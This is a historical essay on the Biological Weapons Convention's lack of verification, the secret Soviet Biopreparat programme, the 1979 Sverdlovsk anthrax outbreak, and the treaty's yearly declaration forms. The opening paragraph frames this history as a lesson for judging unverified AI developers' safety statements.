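# The Biological Weapons Convention's unverified declarations and what they imply for declarations about AI safety

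## A ban on biological weapons without inspectors, 1969–1975

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the treaty by which most of the world's states have given up biological weapons, meaning germs and natural poisons prepared for use against people, animals or crops. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975, and now binds 189 states. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. It has never had inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly forms about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but nobody checks those forms either. AI developers now issue statements about the safety steps they have followed, often with no outsider able to check them, and the BWC's history helps show how far such statements can be trusted.

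The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which preceded the BWC, bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not their manufacture or storage. Thirty-five states also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, as Marie Isabelle Chevrier recounts in her chapter of McLaughlin and Nixdorff's *BWPP Biological Weapons Reader* (2009). For those governments the Protocol was in effect a promise not to use these weapons first, and they could lawfully keep a stockpile. The BWC's drafters aimed to ban stockpiles of biological weapons.

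### A test of purpose

Under Article I, each state undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. Toxins are poisons that living things make, and the ban covers synthetic copies too. The same ban applies to weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Article II gave members nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy what they had or turn it to peaceful use.

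The convention applies what the jurist Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in an introductory note to the treaty on the United Nations' legal website, calls a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion, instead of listing forbidden germs. A vaccine institute may keep anthrax, but a state that grows it by the ton, with no vaccine programme or anything else to account for the amount, is in breach. A great advantage of this rule is that it cannot go out of date, because it covers even an agent that nobody had thought of in 1972 as soon as someone makes it for a hostile purpose.

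Little about a building shows whether it is lawful under Article I. The same fermenters can make medicines, dairy products, solvents or weapons agents, a problem arms controllers call dual use. An inspector would have to judge whether a facility holds more of a legal substance than its stated purpose can explain, which is harder than counting missiles. Defensive work makes the judgment harder still, because Article I allows agents for protective purposes, and people who develop vaccines and protective gear need real agents. The article also doesn't mention research, so a government can study a pathogen without breaking the treaty, and it initially decides for itself where research ends and banned development begins.

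How the American government applied the test to itself shows what compliance looked like in practice. A memorandum among the U.S. State Department's published records recommended that the President approve a list of peaceful purposes. It also recommended that he ask the heads of the relevant departments to certify, before the nine months ran out on 26 December 1975, that every activity holding agents or toxins served a purpose on the list, that the total quantities held were committed to those activities, and that any weapons or delivery equipment were gone. All heads of federal departments and agencies certified full compliance in January 1976, according to the State Department's history of the negotiations, published under the treaty's full name. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but each official was vouching to the President for his or her own department, and the treaty gave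 no other state a right to check the certificates.

### What a doubtful state can do

Two articles deal with suspected violations. Under Article V, the parties agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems that arise, directly or through procedures within the United Nations. The article sets no deadline, does not require parties to allow site visits, and creates no body to decide whether an answer is adequate. In 1980 the parties agreed that any of them could call a consultative meeting of experts, but this added no power to inspect.

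Article VI is the stronger of the two. A state that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, which may open an investigation, and every party has promised to cooperate with it. The complaint should include all possible evidence, so the accuser has to gather proof before any official investigation begins. Each of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia in the Soviet Union's old seat, Britain, France and China) can also veto the investigation. The Soviet Union could therefore block any inquiry into itself. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet organisation, would soon house much of a secret weapons programme.

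Delegates saw this problem at the time. In *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* (2001), Nicholas Sims, a British scholar of the treaty, describes the attempt to fix it. Neutral and non-aligned states, led on this point by Alva Myrdal of Sweden, wanted to split the procedure in two. The Council would first treat fact-finding as a procedural matter, on which the UN Charter allows no veto, and permanent members could use the veto only later, when the Council decided whether to act on the facts. The permanent members replied with the "chain of events" argument, which holds that a procedural first step may lead to enforcement and so is also open to the veto. The sponsors eventually withdrew all their amendments. No state lodged an Article VI complaint until 2022. Sims, writing when the procedure had gone unused for a quarter of a century, thought the veto was the reason.

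### Why the negotiators left verification out

Verification means collecting and checking evidence, by agreed rules, to judge whether a party keeps its obligations. The BWC lacked it, although other arms agreements of the period did not. Tuzmukhamedov points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that the Latin American nuclear-free zone had its own agency, and that the American-Soviet agreements on strategic weapons relied on satellites, radars and other means of watching from a distance. Satellites cannot easily find germ weapons, because a plant that makes them looks from above like any other laboratory or factory.

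The idea of a separate biological treaty came from Britain, whose Ministry of Defence had concluded during the 1960s that the country was vulnerable to biological attack, that biological weapons had limited strategic and tactical value, and that the Soviet Union was not a suitable target for them. A British working paper presented in 1968 proposed access for the authorities to any research that might give rise to allegations, and a UN body of experts to investigate them. Even so, Chevrier writes, British officials accepted that verification as the nuclear field understood it was not feasible for biology, and hoped to rely on quick, near-automatic investigation of complaints. This complicates the common account in which the Soviet government struck inspections out of a Western text. The Ministry of Defence doubted that the Soviet Union, China or the United States would ever accept a ban that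 nobody could verify, but the Foreign Office overruled it and presented a draft treaty in July 1969.

That draft had no on-site inspection either, but it banned the use of biological weapons outright and also banned research aimed at producing them. Allegations of use would go to the UN Secretary-General, where no veto applied, and other complaints would go to the Security Council.

The United States came to support the British draft after deciding to give up its own biological weapons. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological programmes in 1969, and the summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* trace it through to President Nixon's statement of 25 November that year. Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare unconditionally, confined the programme to defensive research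 and backed the British proposal. He extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991) observe in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* that this order was unusual for arms control, since a major possessor gave up the weapons first and negotiated afterwards. It also changed what the Americans needed from a treaty, because they had already disarmed and a promise from everyone else, checked or not, looked like a gain that required no further concession.

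The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but on 30 March 1971 it dropped that demand and submitted its own draft covering only biological weapons. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, written the same day, called this a substantial shift toward the American position and attributed it partly to an expectation that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol. The Soviet draft omitted the bans on use and research and sent all complaints to the Security Council.

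In the weeks that followed, Kissinger told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that neither draft provided for on-site verification and that no such verification could be effective without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". He added that biological weapons had questionable utility. All agencies therefore considered the complaint procedures "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

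This argument depends on biological weapons being nearly useless, because a procedure is adequate only if the violations it misses would matter little, whether or not a better one is available. British officials were less sure that the weapons would remain so. They hurried partly because new technology could make biological weapons an integral part of some states' armaments, and a ban would be easier to get before that happened. This is also a reason to want verification, since a cheater would gain more as the science improved. Meselson and colleagues wrote two decades later that certain airborne agents could in theory approach the killing power of thermonuclear warheads of the same weight, though they thought reliable weapons would take a major effort to develop.

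Neither superpower wanted international inspection. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) attributes the lack of intrusive inspection to Cold War rivalry, with each side suspecting the other of continuing its work in secret, and notes that the United States also resisted constraints on its biodefence work. According to Meselson and colleagues, the Americans did not seek international verification because they knew what difficulties and delays it would bring, and the Soviet government did not seek it because at that time it generally preferred each state to rely on its own intelligence. Neither superpower therefore had to refuse a request from the other. Sweden and some other states asked for more verification but did not get it.

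Sims gives a harsher explanation. He argues that the American-Soviet talks between April and August 1971 "gutted" the British draft because Nixon, and especially Kissinger, wanted almost any biological treaty finished quickly to clear the way for the strategic arms agreement known as SALT I. Kissinger's memorandum does not mention SALT, but it does show him working to a timetable, with an agreed text by late summer, UN approval in the autumn and signature early in 1972. The two explanations are broadly compatible. Officials who thought inspection impractical and the weapons marginal had little reason to spend another year on the treaty, whatever their other priorities.

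America's allies were unhappy with the result. When the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts on 5 August 1971, no other Western state would co-sponsor the American one. Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands did not become co-sponsors until 28 September. British officials privately doubted that a duty to consult and cooperate would deter anyone set on cheating. But in November the minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that the text was "the best available compromise in the circumstances" and that reopening it could put the whole treaty at risk (Hansard, 1971). The UN General Assembly approved it on 16 December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it found the international controls inadequate, and then banned the weapons in domestic law. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the treaty a "sham", chiefly because it left out chemical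 weapons.

What remained, in the words of Ward (2004), was verification "implicitly predicated upon self-policing" by the parties.

### Confidence-building, declarations and verification

Three terms recur in the later history, and diplomats do not always distinguish them. A declaration is a party's own account of what it holds or does. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an agreed exchange of information meant to reduce doubts between states. In the BWC, states exchange this information on yearly forms, and the set that one state files for a year is its return. Verification requires someone other than the declaring state to check the declaration against evidence under agreed rules. The same document can serve as a CBM or as part of a verification system. If a state leaves a laboratory off a CBM return, the procedure has no way to detect the omission, though another government's spies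 might. Under a verification system, the omission is itself a breach, and there are people whose job is to find it.

The legal status differs too. Members adopted the CBMs by consensus at a Review Conference, the meeting held about every five years to examine how the treaty is working, so the forms are politically binding but not required by treaty law. Richard Guthrie treats this as the key difference in CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a briefing on a treaty meeting in Geneva. He writes that confidence-building arrangements are usually less formal, while verification measures are legally binding. Some analysts, he writes, consider them two distinct activities, but many others place them at different points on a continuum.

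The disagreement over whether transparency and verification differ in degree or in kind has practical consequences. If they differ only in degree, fuller forms, voluntary visits and published returns could gradually lead to verification. If they differ in kind, improving the forms will not produce verification and may take time away from pursuing it. Guthrie reports that some states parties regard voluntary transparency exercises as a distraction from formal verification, while others see them as a way of trying out ideas for it. He says it is broadly agreed that the existing returns lack the detail needed to assess whether a state is complying.

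Unlike the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 makes declarations compulsory. An international organisation sends inspectors to check them, and a member that suspects another can request a short-notice inspection that the other has no right to refuse. The United Nations' background paper on the BWC (2025) notes that the treaty has no implementing organisation, and by Tuzmukhamedov's measure the BWC's fifteen articles are barely half as long as the chemical treaty's Article VIII.

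## The Soviet weapons programme under the treaty, 1972–1986

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official papers. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it stated that it possessed no biological weapons and so had nothing to destroy under Article II. In fact, at about the time their diplomats were negotiating the ban, Soviet leaders had decided to build a larger and more advanced weapons programme than the one they already had. The new programme ran for about twenty years.

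Apart from that one assurance, the Soviet government had no declarations to make, and no form for them existed. Experts worked out the details of the yearly forms only in April 1987, according to a 1991 article by Meselson and colleagues, and the Soviet government sent in its first data that October, according to a State Department cable. The programme's first dozen years under the treaty therefore show what a state could do under a ban with neither inspectors nor declarations, but they can't show that declarations failed.

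### The decision to expand

Almost everything known about the decision comes from people who took no part in it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that the documents remain classified and that none of the officers who ran the programme has talked about it except to deny it. For their long history of the programme, he and Milton Leitenberg relied mostly on scientists from Biopreparat, where even managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its choices. Zilinskas can date the decision only to between 1969 and 1971, though he also calls it the 1972 decision.

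The Soviet military had worked on germ weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the work was going badly, and some commanders wanted to end it because nuclear weapons seemed to make it pointless. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and then Khrushchev, had kept modern genetics out of Soviet teaching until 1964, and most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology in the early 1970s.

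Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who had risen quickly in both the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party, wanted to close this gap. He was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov presented genetic engineering as a weapons technology because that was the quickest way to get money for it. Ovchinnikov is credited with saying that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought he had done more than anyone to win the leadership over. One of them, Vladimir Pasechnik, had heard from friends that Ovchinnikov set out his case in a memorandum to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, but had never read it. Ovchinnikov also had an ally in the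 General Staff, Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor and general who had run the existing programme since the 1950s.

Both men could point to an American threat. Reporters had watched the United States destroy its stocks after Nixon renounced biological weapons, but Soviet officials seemed unimpressed. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, as they were being turned over to cancer research, he complained that the visit was superficial. Former scientists recalled KGB officers telling them in briefings that the Americans were continuing their programme in secret. Zilinskas believes that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this was false. But their agencies often exaggerated American strength in reports to the General Staff, which helped generals obtain funds.

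Any judgement of the treaty depends partly on how many of the Soviet decision-makers believed that the United States had a hidden programme. Leaders who sincerely feared one might have accepted inspections in return for access to American sites. Leaders who wanted a secret advantage would have evaded any treaty they could. Zilinskas finds signs of both motives but, with the archives closed, can't say which weighed more.

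He does count the high chance of keeping the programme secret among the six factors behind the decision. Secrecy meant the weapons could not deter other countries, but once the Soviet Union had signed the treaty, it could not admit to having them. The ban affected how the government ran the programme, though it did not stop it. Officials classified the germ programme more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal, and created a special "F clearance" for the few people allowed to know its purpose.

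### A civilian organisation with a military purpose

The General Staff abolished the directorate that had run the old programme and set up the 15th Directorate, which Smirnov headed until he retired in 1985. It controlled the Ministry of Defence's own institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. These were closed military sites, the kind that foreign intelligence services would watch in any case.

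The new part of the programme was Biopreparat, whose creation was ordered by a top-secret edict in 1971. It took shape from about 1974 within the state agency for the microbiological industry, which made medicines, dietary supplements and protein for animal feed. Biopreparat was officially a civilian enterprise, but it answered to the 15th Directorate. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the new institutes a real civilian field to use as cover. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, describes Biopreparat as a massive research organisation built behind a civilian cover story.

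Its main research institutes were at Obolensk and Lyubuchany near Moscow, at Koltsovo in Siberia and in Leningrad, where Pasechnik directed the institute. A development and production plant stood at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The agriculture ministry also worked on diseases of crops and livestock, the health ministry had its own units, and five institutes of the Academy of Sciences took part. The Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised Soviet arms development, oversaw the whole programme.

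The cover story, which officials called a "legend", had two layers. The first, for outsiders and local residents, was that the institutes did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. The second, for staff who saw too much to believe the first, was that they were working on defence against germ weapons, which Article I permits. Only people with F clearance, about 30 of the 4,200 staff at Koltsovo, officially learned that the purpose was offensive. Many others must have guessed, and one senior scientist, Igor Domaradskij, remarked that only a child could have failed to understand. The defensive legend suited a state bound by the treaty. If an outsider had found dangerous germs, most of the staff could have given the prepared explanation without knowingly lying.

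No official count of the programme's size has ever been published. The usual estimates give Biopreparat 30,000 to 40,000 employees and about 40 to 45 sites, including factories held in reserve for wartime production. These estimates count everyone on the payroll, including people doing real civilian work and technicians who knew nothing about weapons, but leave out the military institutes and the other ministries. The plant at Stepnogorsk could have produced an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. This figure is the plant's wartime capacity and is not evidence of a stockpile of that size. Even so, Zilinskas has no doubt that the Soviet programme was by far the largest of its kind in the world.

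The Soviet programme turned to genetic engineering, whereas every other national programme had used traditional microbiology, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book. According to the same summary, Soviet weapons designers, who were working in breach of the ban, also seem to have benefited from documents that the United States declassified in the 1970s about its own discontinued programme.

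### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

An accident brought the programme closest to public exposure. One of the military institutes occupied a site known as Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody had replaced it, according to the review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The machines then ran for several hours, and the wind carried the escaping anthrax spores south across the city. Anthrax is a bacterial disease mainly of livestock, and people who breathe in its spores usually die unless they get treatment early. The release almost certainly happened on Monday 2 April 1979, according to *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994).

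The first patients reached hospital on 4 April, but doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April. The next day the authorities began sending suspected cases to a single hospital. They buried the dead in one part of a city cemetery, in coffins with chlorinated lime. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Posters and newspapers warned people against uninspected meat, so residents of Sverdlovsk heard the false explanation nearly a year before foreign governments did. The KGB confiscated the hospital and public health records. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military kept the nature of the outbreak even from local health officials, who might have saved more lives had they known.

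Word of the outbreak reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. Early in 1980 the paper published a fuller report, which described an explosion at a secret military installation and about a thousand deaths. American analysts reexamined satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. In mid-March 1980 the US embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. A State Department spokesman then told the press that the outbreak raised questions about Soviet compliance, while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva for its first Review Conference.

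On 20 March a Soviet foreign ministry official replied that there had been an outbreak of anthrax but that it had natural causes, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. He denied any connection with the treaty and suggested that someone was trying to cast doubt on the treaty's effectiveness. In the Soviet account, people had fallen ill after eating meat from infected animals, which private sellers had sold in breach of veterinary rules. A State Department spokesman at first called this "plausible", according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*, but senior officials later said they were not satisfied. The Soviet news agency TASS accused Washington of forging the charge as an excuse to stockpile its own biological weapons.

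### The scientists who believed the Soviet account

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long argued for a ban on biological weapons, examined the evidence in 1980 at the CIA's request and was sceptical of the American case. Much of the evidence came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and the reports did not mention intestinal anthrax, which made Meselson doubt how much the informants knew. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk on a fellowship that April had noticed nothing unusual. Over the following years, the Reagan administration also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in South-East Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, found that the evidence did not support the charge, which gave him some reason to doubt the same agencies about anthrax.

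Soviet officials refused for years to discuss the outbreak, despite numerous American requests recorded in the memorandum *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979*. In August 1986 Meselson met four Soviet physicians in Moscow, and in April 1988 a Soviet delegation that included two of them toured the United States, speaking to more than 200 scientists and officials. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) sets out their account. The physicians said 96 people had fallen ill, 79 with intestinal and 17 with skin anthrax, and that 64 of the intestinal cases had died. They traced the infection to a single 29-ton batch of bone meal from a plant in nearby Aramil, where they said staff had kept no record of sterilisation times and had moved raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows. By their account, farmers had fed the bone meal to their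 animals and illegally sold meat from the sick ones. To explain why almost no children had fallen ill, the physicians said that families saved scarce meat for whichever adult did the heaviest work and that schools served only inspected meat.

Meselson found this "plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. He wrote that further Soviet cooperation could remove any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural, and he told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He still wanted a full investigation and kept asking to visit the city, but he was wrong about the cause. The physicians had treated the patients, so they could answer detailed questions. They showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines, and Meselson himself had noted that inhaled and eaten anthrax are hard to tell apart from symptoms alone, because the toxin spreads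 through the whole body. The damage that would have identified inhaled anthrax was in tissue between the lungs, and American scientists did not see that evidence until the 1990s. The Soviet side had chosen which evidence outsiders could check, and all of it was consistent with the Soviet account.

The CIA dismissed the Soviet account as a fabrication in a May 1988 report whose title included the words "The Deception Continues". The CIA was right, but most of its evidence was secret, so outside scientists were little better able to check its conclusion than the Soviet one.

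### The field study

Meselson finally got permission to go in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted to the weapons programme. He led a team to the city that June and returned in August 1993. His wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, directed the household interviews. Another member, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated victims in 1979 and was one of the physicians Meselson had met in Moscow.

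With the official records gone, Meselson and colleagues had to rebuild the list of victims. They started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families, and checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. To learn where each patient had lived, worked and spent the days before falling ill, they interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their relatives. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which left 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

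Investigators knew both the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, survivors as well as dead, and mapped where each had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty were probably within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Eighteen patients worked at one ceramics factory in the strip. Farther out, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

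The exposure date came from five patients, army reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes that week at a base next to Compound 19. The first class met on Monday 2 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed wind blowing along the strip for most of that day. It did not blow that way again before the first patients fell ill, and rarely did so during the rest of April. The first cases in people and animals followed two or three days later. Many victims lived in other parts of the city, but nearly all had spent that day downwind of one military site, which contaminated meat can't easily explain.

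The study also corrected the American account of the outbreak. Because new cases kept appearing for weeks, US analysts had assumed that an airborne release caused the early deaths and infected meat the later ones. Meselson and colleagues concluded that one airborne release could account for all of them, because spores can lie dormant in the lungs, in one fatal case for 43 days. They also found that military personnel had played little if any part in the medical response, whereas the CIA had cited almost exclusive military control as evidence of a weapons accident. The death toll was far below the thousand or more given in some press and intelligence reports. It could be slightly higher than 66, since the team did no interviews inside Compound 19, but the official list seemed to include most or all of the dead.

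The study established where the anthrax came from, but not whether the work at Compound 19 broke the treaty. A small amount of anthrax for testing vaccines would have been legal. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, and wrote that the nature of the compound's work remained to be learned. American intelligence had estimated up to ten kilograms, and one army document gave a figure of tens of kilograms. William Patrick, a veteran of the former American programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figures.

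The case that Compound 19 made weapons agents rests on other evidence. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, described industrial production there, and Zilinskas likewise says the institute's major function was to mass-produce agents for weapons. Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, said in 1992 that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. Russia's Ministry of Defence has not accepted this. One of its generals said in 1998 that the site had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. Both sides agree that there was anthrax at the site but dispute its quantity and purpose, which determine whether Article I prohibited it.

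### How much the West knew

The Soviet programme had aroused suspicion before news of the accident leaked. In March 1980 a committee of American intelligence agencies wrote in the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* that the Sverdlovsk site had "long been suspected" of research and development on biological warfare agents. Meselson notes that the American press had reported suspected weapons sites in several Soviet cities, including Sverdlovsk, before 1979. Writers often say that the programme went undetected, but this is too strong, as is the Scientific American article's claim that Western analysts had "completely missed any clue" before the leak.

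Proving a violation was harder than suspecting a site, though. The CIA's first report on the rumours, in October 1979, found too little evidence to blame the deaths on illegal weapons stocks. By March 1980 the committee saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. State Department analysts dissented. They accepted that the accident pointed to weapons stocks but thought there was too little evidence to show current production.

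American officials publicly raised questions about Soviet compliance in 1980, and under Reagan they maintained that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty. In about 1982, State Department lawyers considered how the United States might formally charge the Soviet Union with a violation, but the government never took a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency published *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, which argued that the Soviet effort was larger than any peaceful or protective purpose could justify and was quickly adopting new biotechnology. A secret memorandum written for several agencies before the Soviet Union dissolved, and since released by the CIA, also discussed a Soviet programme that used advanced biotechnology to make biological and chemical agents.

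American agencies suspected a programme, correctly identified one of its main sites and guessed that it was using genetic engineering. They did not know how far the genetic work had gone, and they badly underestimated the programme's size. Most importantly, they did not know that much of it was in the nominally civilian institutes of Biopreparat. Western governments learned this only when Pasechnik defected in 1989 and Alibek in 1992. Before 1987 there was no agreed procedure for the Soviet government even to list laboratories such as Obolensk and Koltsovo, so analysts had no official statement to compare with satellite photographs.

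## The first declarations and the exposure of the Soviet programme, 1986–1996

States first agreed to report on their laboratories at the treaty's second Review Conference, in Geneva in September 1986, and Soviet diplomats were among the keenest supporters. A month later one of them, V. I. Ustinov, described the conference to a group of American scientists in Moscow. According to the summary kept by the National Academy of Sciences (1986), he listed Soviet offers to declare hazardous facilities and publish more research, and said he was surprised that the Americans had reacted badly to Soviet proposals for legally binding measures to strengthen verification. The meeting took place at the institute of Yuri Ovchinnikov, who was abroad at the time. Ovchinnikov was a chemist who had done much to persuade the Soviet leadership of the value of genetic engineering as a weapons technology.

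Biopreparat was by then more than ten years old. Ustinov may not have known its purpose, since few officials had clearance. A government that expects the other side to refuse inspections can also propose them at little risk, though there is no direct evidence that Soviet leaders reasoned this way.

### What states agreed to report

The stated purpose of the exchange was to prevent or reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. A state with a lawful laboratory that looked alarming from outside could explain it before anyone made an accusation. The delegates did not claim that the exchange would expose a state that lied. They left the details to a meeting of scientific and technical experts, which they scheduled for 31 March to 15 April 1987, according to the conference report *Calls strengthen biological weapons ban*.

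The experts worked out four measures. Each year a state would describe its high-containment laboratories and report unusual outbreaks of disease. It would also encourage its scientists to publish research related to the treaty, and promote contacts between them and foreign colleagues.

According to Meselson and colleagues, a state had to list every maximum containment laboratory (P4 or BL4, for the most dangerous germs), whatever its purpose. It had to list laboratories at the next level down, P3, only if they specialised in defence against biological weapons. Under these rules the United States apparently did not have to declare Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, although the army did biological defence work there. A state with no such laboratories and no unusual outbreaks was not explicitly required to file anything, so other governments could not tell whether a state that filed nothing had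 nothing to report, had not bothered or was hiding something.

The third Review Conference, in September 1991, tried to repair these faults. It added a sheet on which a state could tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare", revised the existing measures and created three new ones. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1992) reproduces the whole set, which states have used with small changes ever since.

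| Form | What a state reports | Since |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Maximum containment laboratories | 1987, revised 1991 |
| A, part 2 | Its biological defence programme and the main sites | 1991 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease, especially unusual ones | 1987, revised 1991 |
| C | Its policy on publishing biological research | 1987 |
| D | Conferences and opportunities for scientific exchange | 1987, revised 1991 |
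| E | Laws and regulations that put the treaty into effect | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | 1991 |
| G | Factories that make vaccines for people | 1991 |

The forms vary greatly in how much detail they require. For part 2 of Form A, a state with a defence programme describes the programme's aims, funding and chain of command, then completes a sheet for each facility that devotes a substantial share of its resources to the work. The sheet covers the floor area at each containment level, the numbers of soldiers, civilians, scientists and technicians, and the money spent on research, development and testing. It also covers the past year's publications, the germs studied and any outdoor work with aerosols, the fine airborne particles in which a weapon would spread germs. For Form E, a state only fills in a grid of yes-or-no boxes. For Form G, it gives only a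 factory's name, its address and the diseases its vaccines prevent. Factories that make only animal vaccines are exempt, although the Soviet agriculture ministry had its own part in the weapons programme.

Form B has a line for the suspected source of an outbreak. If the form had existed in 1979, a Soviet official could have written "infected meat" there and submitted a complete form. The 1991 conference recommended that states report any unusual outbreak near a declared laboratory with particular care. This would have drawn attention to Sverdlovsk if the Soviet Union had declared the laboratory there.

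Form F asks for the most awkward information. A state must say whether it has run an offensive programme at any time since 1 January 1946 and, if so, summarise its work on production, testing, weapons and stockpiles, and the destruction of what it made. A state that answers honestly admits to violating the treaty if its programme continued after it joined, but not if the programme had ended by then.

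States were to send their returns for the previous calendar year to the UN Department for Disarmament Affairs by 15 April each year. The conference asked the Secretary-General to receive, compile and distribute the information, but assigned nobody to check it. Later changes were minor. A United Nations background paper describes the 2011 revision as an attempt to make the forms easier to use, and the 2011 conference also dropped Form D.

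### What the Soviet government declared

From October 1987 until early 1992, the Soviet Union, and then Russia, took part in the exchange while still running the weapons programme. This is the only period for which a reader can compare a state's returns with a large violation that insiders later described. The comparison is harder than it should be because the United Nations circulated the returns to governments instead of publishing them. When the Secretary-General compiled a report on the exchange in 1991, the preparatory committee recommended leaving it untranslated and printing two copies for each state. The best public evidence now comes from a few American cables, notes of scientists' meetings and the counts made by Meselson and colleagues.

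The Soviet government filed its first return in October 1987 and its second the following April. Nikita Smidovich, a foreign ministry official, told American scientists in May 1988 that the Council of Ministers had organised data collection across several agencies, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1988). He stressed that his government had gone beyond what the rules required by declaring all its P3 laboratories and listing publications by scientists at its military institutes. He was disappointed that so few other states had taken part.

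The Soviet return looked fuller than the American one. Meselson and colleagues counted in it four military research centres with P3 laboratories and eight civilian centres with P4 laboratories. The United States had declared one P3 laboratory, which worked under contract to the army, and five centres at or near P4. The Soviet government also listed a military unit in Sverdlovsk, the Division of Military Epidemiology, although it said the unit had no containment laboratory and so did not need to be declared.

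The military entries were surprisingly complete. The US State Department's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988), a cable to the embassy in Moscow, records that the Soviet list named two institutes for biological defence. One was an institute of military medicine in Leningrad, and the other was a Scientific Research Institute for Microbiology with facilities in Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk. Zilinskas lists four main offensive sites under the Ministry of Defence in the 1980s: institutes in Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and a test ground on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, code-named Aralsk-7. If the "Aralsk" on the Soviet list was that test ground, as seems likely, Soviet officials had declared all four sites to the UN.

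Soviet officials lied about what the sites were for. The return presented them as centres of biological defence, the same cover story that many of the programme's staff had been given. The entry therefore appeared lawful, and a reader who accepted it had no reason to ask more. The description of the Sverdlovsk unit is especially hard to believe. Zilinskas lists the site as an Institute of Military Technical Problems and counts it among the main offensive facilities of the decade. Its workers had released anthrax over the city eight years before the first return.

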